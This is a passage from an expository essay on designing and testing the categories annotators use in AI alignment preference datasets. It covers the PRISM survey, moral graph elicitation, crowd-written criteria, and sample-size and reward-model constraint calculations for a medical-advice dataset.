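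|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | Factuality (89) |
| Friendliness and care | 23% | None |
| Usefulness | 22% | Helpfulness (90) |
| Politeness | 22% | None |
| Keeping people safe | 21% | Safety (81) |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | Fluency (87) |
| No bias or attempts to influence the user | 18% | None |
| Several viewpoints | 10% | Diversity (76) |
| Creativity | 9% | Creativity (70) |

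The low percentages don't show that the sliders exaggerated what people care about. People leave out what they take for granted, as they did when Schuman and Presser asked what children should learn. The wording of the open question probably mattered too, since it asked about "personality traits", which may have encouraged people to mention friendliness and politeness.

The written answers are most useful for showing disagreements that don't show up in the slider ratings. Factuality received an average rating of 89, but people disagreed about what it required. Some wanted the AI to present all sides, some wanted it to follow expert sources, and others wanted it to include unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A response about vaccines could satisfy one group and infuriate another. In one of the conversations the researchers checked, a user dismissed accurate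 answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Participants also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and whether it should have guardrails. About 15% mentioned humanlikeness, and of those, 57% wanted a humanlike AI and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% were against, with opponents often seeing them as censorship. Many answers included conditions that a single slider can't record, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it.

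These wishes seem fairly stable. When *PRISM-X* participants saw what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own words is easy, and 46.8% edited the text when they had the chance, but most edits were small.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted an existing list of human values to sort the written answers. The list included forgiveness and inner harmony, which nobody had asked an AI for. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. The researchers chose not to include a category for brevity or style because they were interested in broader values, and some requests to be concise ended up under "easy to understand". The survey also had no slider for length, the feature most strongly tied to the scores.

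## Choosing and testing the categories of an alignment dataset

The PRISM survey could have included a slider for response length only if its designers had guessed beforehand that length would matter. Several recent projects try to depend less on such guesses. Some let people describe what they care about, some infer the categories from people's choices, and one shows people a wider range of responses. Each method still uses a category scheme somewhere, and a developer who copies the method should know where.

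### Interviewing people instead of giving them a list

The most open approach replaces the list with an interview. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) does this with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. It starts from a difficult message that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Each participant discusses with GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, or what they attended to when they faced a similar choice. GPT-4 then writes a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit. One card from the trial was about helping the girl decide without pushing any agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more life experience.

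The second stage compares the cards. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers link the first value to the second. The links form the "moral graph", and a value ranks highly if many links lead to it, especially from values that rank highly themselves.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics, and three contentious messages. Each person took about 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 values and 100 links. When participants saw where their value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. People who had started with a slogan were as likely as anyone else to say that the final values expressed what they cared about.

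The interviewer's instructions set the category scheme by defining a value as something a person attends to when choosing and finds worthwhile in itself. Under that definition, "the chatbot should refuse to discuss abortion" isn't a value, though it may be what some people want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper, presents the filtering of ideological slogans as a strength of the method. Filtering is a strength when the slogan stands in for a deeper concern. But some people have thought hard about abortion and believe it is wrong in all circumstances. The interview turns their conviction into something milder, and the graph then shows more agreement than exists.

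The stories are a bigger worry, because GPT-4 writes them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A split-form test could check this by giving half the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If most of them call that change wiser too, the link reflects the storytelling. The links also rest on few judgments. Each person saw three stories, so the 100 links averaged at most 15 votes each.

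### Letting people add their own criteria

OpenAI still used a list of criteria for a good response, but wrote a new one for each message. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 messages. They then rated the pre-written criteria and could write and rate their own. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues turned the results into a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 messages.

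Each person rated six pre-written criteria per message from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For example, when the message asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, people wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials. On average they objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy.

The researchers then scored new responses by how well they met the criteria, and had 982 people rank responses to 140 of the messages. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed with the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. One of the three responses to each message had been rewritten to fit the criteria, so this is a fair test of whether people like responses that meet the criteria, but it can't show whether the criteria left something out.

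The scoring formula gives new criteria written by participants less weight than pre-written ones. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and only the participant who wrote a new criterion ever rated it. A pre-written criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average scores 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2, so it outweighs a new one that its author rated 9. Caution is reasonable when only one person has rated a criterion, but the researchers could have shown the new criteria to later participants to find out whether anyone agreed.

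Hitzig and colleagues also used language models to decide which criteria were too vague or contradictory to keep, and to help produce a shorter version with up to four "compatible" criteria per message. Whether criteria are compatible is debatable. For example, one parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", and the four criteria for that message include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would say no response can do both. Hitzig and colleagues also released the longer version, so anyone who dislikes their selection can make another. They warn that the pre-written criteria may have anchored people's answers.

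### Working backwards from people's choices

A developer who already has a large set of comparisons might try to recover the categories from them. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) did this with 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two responses. They used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different preferences, and then to group these into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the choices. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

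*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) is more restrictive. It has a language model explain each choice using five dimensions fixed in advance, such as style and harmlessness, with five features under each. Letting the model name reasons freely avoids that restriction, but both methods rely on a model's guess about why a person chose a response. If a visitor chose the longer response, GPT-4o may well write "thoroughness", even though nobody asked the visitor why.

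In a test of the 21 categories, 50 people looked at other people's choices and picked likely reasons from a list. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. That estimate is too generous, because people seldom use an "other" category even when major items are missing, as the fault-tree experiments found, and because the list included a reason that GPT-4o had written for the specific comparison.

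The 1% cut-off matters more for medical advice than for general chat. It corresponds to about 183 choices, so it would exclude a concern about dangerous drug interactions that decided 100 choices. The researchers had also dropped every tie at the start.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes people instead of choices. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model is trained to predict the person's other ratings from that description. On the four large datasets tested, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Grouping people by these descriptions also predicted their ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

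People can read and correct these descriptions more easily than a list of numbers. But all the datasets used forced choices, so the descriptions can't include objections that people had no way to record. Applying the method to the Moral Machine might produce a description of a visitor as valuing women's lives above men's, when the visitor had only been breaking a tie.

### Widening the responses people choose between

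Better labels won't help much if all the responses are alike. The earlier question about painkillers seemed to require a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness until a third answer was available. To look for this problem on a large scale, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. For instance, a reply to someone struggling with a loss might draw on religious faith or stay secular.

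Although people within each country differed widely, the English responses of the 21 language models the researchers tested nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. On average, a set of four responses collected this way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

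They then trained two Llama models on both kinds of set. An AI judge chose the preferred responses, always favouring one value, such as tradition, to test whether a model could learn that value from the responses on offer. With the usual candidates, even PRISM's originals from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the same models without fine-tuning. With the wider sets, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge scored the results, so the experiment is good evidence of what the models could learn but provides little evidence of whether people would like the result.

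Zhang and colleagues used the wider sets to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Its categories are implicit in the candidate responses. A model determined what counted as diverse, and the researchers tested that diversity on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional against secular values and survival against self-expression. Four responses to a medical question could differ on both dimensions and still all recommend seeing a doctor. Annotators had to pick one of the four, but they explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and those explanations might show what the responses lacked.

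### A procedure for a dataset about medical advice

Suppose a developer wants annotators to compare responses to health questions. One user wants to stop taking an antidepressant because it makes him tired. The first response tells him to speak to his doctor and says little else. The second also explains withdrawal symptoms, why people usually reduce the dose gradually, and when to get help urgently.

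The developer should first decide which labels require annotators to apply a written rule and which require them to give an opinion. For example, clinicians can check a response's accuracy against medical guidance, but users are better judges of whether it is patronising. After that, the cases in the earlier sections suggest seven steps.

1. Run an open pilot. Show patients, carers and clinicians some responses and ask what is good or bad about each before they see any labels. Leave out example answers, since the example in Freedman's kidney survey probably inflated the count for age.
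2. Draft a list from what they wrote. Have two people sort the answers independently, and don't drop an attribute just because few people mentioned it. Three people out of 100 might bring up drug interactions, and the other 97 might agree at once if asked.
3. Add ways to decline. "Equally good" and "neither is acceptable" are answers about the two responses. "This should not count" is an answer about an attribute, such as the user's spelling or income, so it needs its own question.
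4. Add a residual answer with a text box, and show the common written answers to later annotators so that other people can rate them too.
5. Randomly assign annotators to two versions of the form, for example with and without a label for "respects the user's right to decide".
6. Repeat a few comparisons later in the session, with the two responses swapped.
7. Publish both forms, both sets of results, and a list of every attribute left out, with how many people raised it, who dropped it and why.

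A method from *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) could improve the pilot. Annotators compared four sample responses to a risky or controversial request, then wrote instructions for how an AI should answer it. Next, they used a new system to explore the decisions that lead to different answers, and wrote the instructions again. For the antidepressant question, one such decision might be whether to assume the man has already spoken to his doctor. Participants said the system helped them see these decisions. But the study had only 15 people across three fields, and everyone used the new system second, so their second drafts might have been better anyway.

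The repeated comparisons need some care too. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, two answers to the same question agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With p = 0.8 this is 0.68, the same as the agreement rate in the small test where ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days. Those people were therefore giving their usual answer about 80% of the time. The 86% to 88% in the kidney studies is a measurement of p itself, so it should be compared with 80% rather than 68%. A low agreement rate is a reason to look at the question again, and not necessarily to drop the annotator.

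There are partial examples of the last step. Freedman and colleagues listed the five attributes they dropped and gave the counts for each. OpenAI reported that it adopted some of the changes suggested by its public survey, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

### How many people the two versions need

Suppose half of annotators prefer the longer response about antidepressants on the first form, and the developer wants to know whether the extra label raises that to 60%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the forms make no difference, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. The number of people needed for each version is

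$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs about 770 people in total. Smaller differences take many more people to detect, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 people per version.

The formula assumes that each person contributes one answer. If each annotator makes ten comparisons, one person's answers will resemble one another, so 385 answers from 39 people give a less precise estimate than 385 answers from 385 people. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers. That is about 1,080 per version, or 108 people making ten comparisons each. This is still far fewer than 385 people, so asking each annotator for several comparisons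 makes sense.

Testing many labels at once raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to test each label at 0.5%, which raises the required sample to about 650 people per version.

Finding no significant difference between the versions also doesn't prove that they are equivalent. With 385 people per version, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a developer can rule out a large effect of the label but not a small one.

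### Training on "this should not count"

An "equally good" answer can count as half a vote for each response, but "this should not count" is harder to use because it isn't a vote for either one. The closest approach that researchers have tested is in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), where people made 20 choices in everyday moral dilemmas. After each choice, one group of 146 people saw three reasons that a program had inferred, such as a concern for privacy, and could confirm or remove each one. Removing a reason moved its weight towards zero in the model of that person's preferences.

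This feedback improved the models' accuracy in predicting people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points. In a parallel experiment about films, the same kind of feedback did not improve accuracy, but people still preferred the descriptions that used it. This is a reason for caution about any method whose main evidence is that participants endorse the result, including the moral graph.

Removing a reason also means only "that isn't why I chose this". Someone who says that spelling should not count is making a claim about how the chatbot should treat everybody, so it makes sense to use the answer as a constraint on the output. Take a message x and a copy x′ that has spelling mistakes but the same medical facts. The developer can train the reward model, r, to fit the comparisons while penalising any change in a response's score between the two messages:

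$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen over rejected}) + \lambda \sum \big(r(x,y) - r(x',y)\big)^2$$

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. In the second, y is a response and λ sets how strictly the constraint applies.

Suppose 88% of annotators prefer the longer response when the message is well spelled, but only 60% do when it has mistakes, perhaps because they assume that a poor speller wants something short. Without the constraint, the longer response leads by about 2.0 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. With a very large λ, the lead has to be the same in both cases. If each case has the same number of comparisons, the best fit is the pooled result of 74%, a lead of about 1.05 points. Which response is better still depends on the comparisons, but the constraint ensures that both users get the same one.

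In the self-driving car example, the same constraint would make the two pedestrians' scores equal, so the learned preference of 0.58 for the woman would fall to zero.

A chatbot may not satisfy a constraint placed on its reward model, so the developer should also send both versions of each message to the finished chatbot and compare the replies. The chatbot may still treat people differently because of their vocabulary or grammar, which are the same in both versions.

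Some user attributes should affect one part of a chatbot's response but not another. A safe dose can depend on the user's age, but the chatbot's willingness to explain it probably shouldn't. Annotators asked whether age should matter therefore need an option such as "only if it changes the medical facts", and any constraint on using age should apply to whether the chatbot explains the dose, not to the dose itself.

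The developer also has to decide how many people must say "this should not count" before it becomes a rule. If 90 out of 100 do, the constraint overrules ten people, but if only 55 do, it overrules 45 and would hide a real disagreement. Ideally, the developer would choose the threshold before seeing the answers. For race, Freedman's argument applies, and the developer should impose the constraint whatever the survey finds.

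### Costs and objections

The obvious objection is cost. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At those rates, 770 people working for 15 minutes each would cost roughly $5,400 to $17,300, plus the time to design the forms and read the written answers. That is a lot for a university team but little for a company preparing a dataset of hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

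Changing the categories also makes results harder to compare, which is why NICE keeps its health questionnaire short. If a developer revises the categories every year, a rise in the chatbot's scores may come from the new form. Keeping a random tenth of annotators on the old form would help show whether it did. In a project the size of Community Alignment, that would be about 360 people, enough to detect a 10-point difference between the forms because the group using the new one is so large.

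Options such as "equally good" can be vague, and a tired annotator may choose them to finish sooner. Asking for a brief reason removes most of the time saved by choosing them. The developer could also ask a random few of the annotators who choose a tie to pick one response anyway, to see whether they lean one way. Ties still give the reward model less information about which response is better, so the developer may need more comparisons.

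A more serious objection is that the test can show that two forms give different results, but not which is right. If the label about the user's right to decide raises support for the longer response from 50% to 60%, people still have to argue about whether annotators should have that right in mind. The developer at least learns from the test that the argument is needed, and publishing both results lets other people join it.

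### Evidence from trained models

Much of this procedure rests on surveys, and the experiments on trained models vary a lot in how closely they resemble chatbot training.

| Step or method | Evidence | Tested on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range of responses | Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Llama | Yes, with an AI judge making the choices |
| Two versions of the form | Kern and colleagues' labels for hateful and offensive tweets | Yes, on BERT, a small classifier |
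| Categories derived from choices | Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the choices in particular categories | Yes, but the categories were GPT-4o's guesses |
| Written value profiles | Sorensen and colleagues' predictions of people's ratings | Yes, on models that predict ratings, not on chatbots |
| Removing a reason | Wojtowicz and colleagues' two experiments | Yes, on small models of individuals |
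| Repeated items | Kidney surveys, where models predicted unstable people less well | Yes, on small models of individuals |
| Open pilot, "equal" option and residual answer | Survey experiments, the kidney study and censuses | No |
| Interviews and crowd-written criteria | Participants' opinions and rankings | No |
| "Should not count" as a constraint | The reasoning above | No |

The published record isn't in the table because its purpose is to let outsiders challenge the choices, and training a model wouldn't test that.

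In the most useful experiment still to be run, all the annotators would judge the same medical questions and responses, but only half would get the extra answer options. The developer would train one chatbot on each half's answers, then ask people who had seen neither set of options to compare the two chatbots. The developer could also test whether the chatbot trained with the extra options treats the good and the bad speller more alike.
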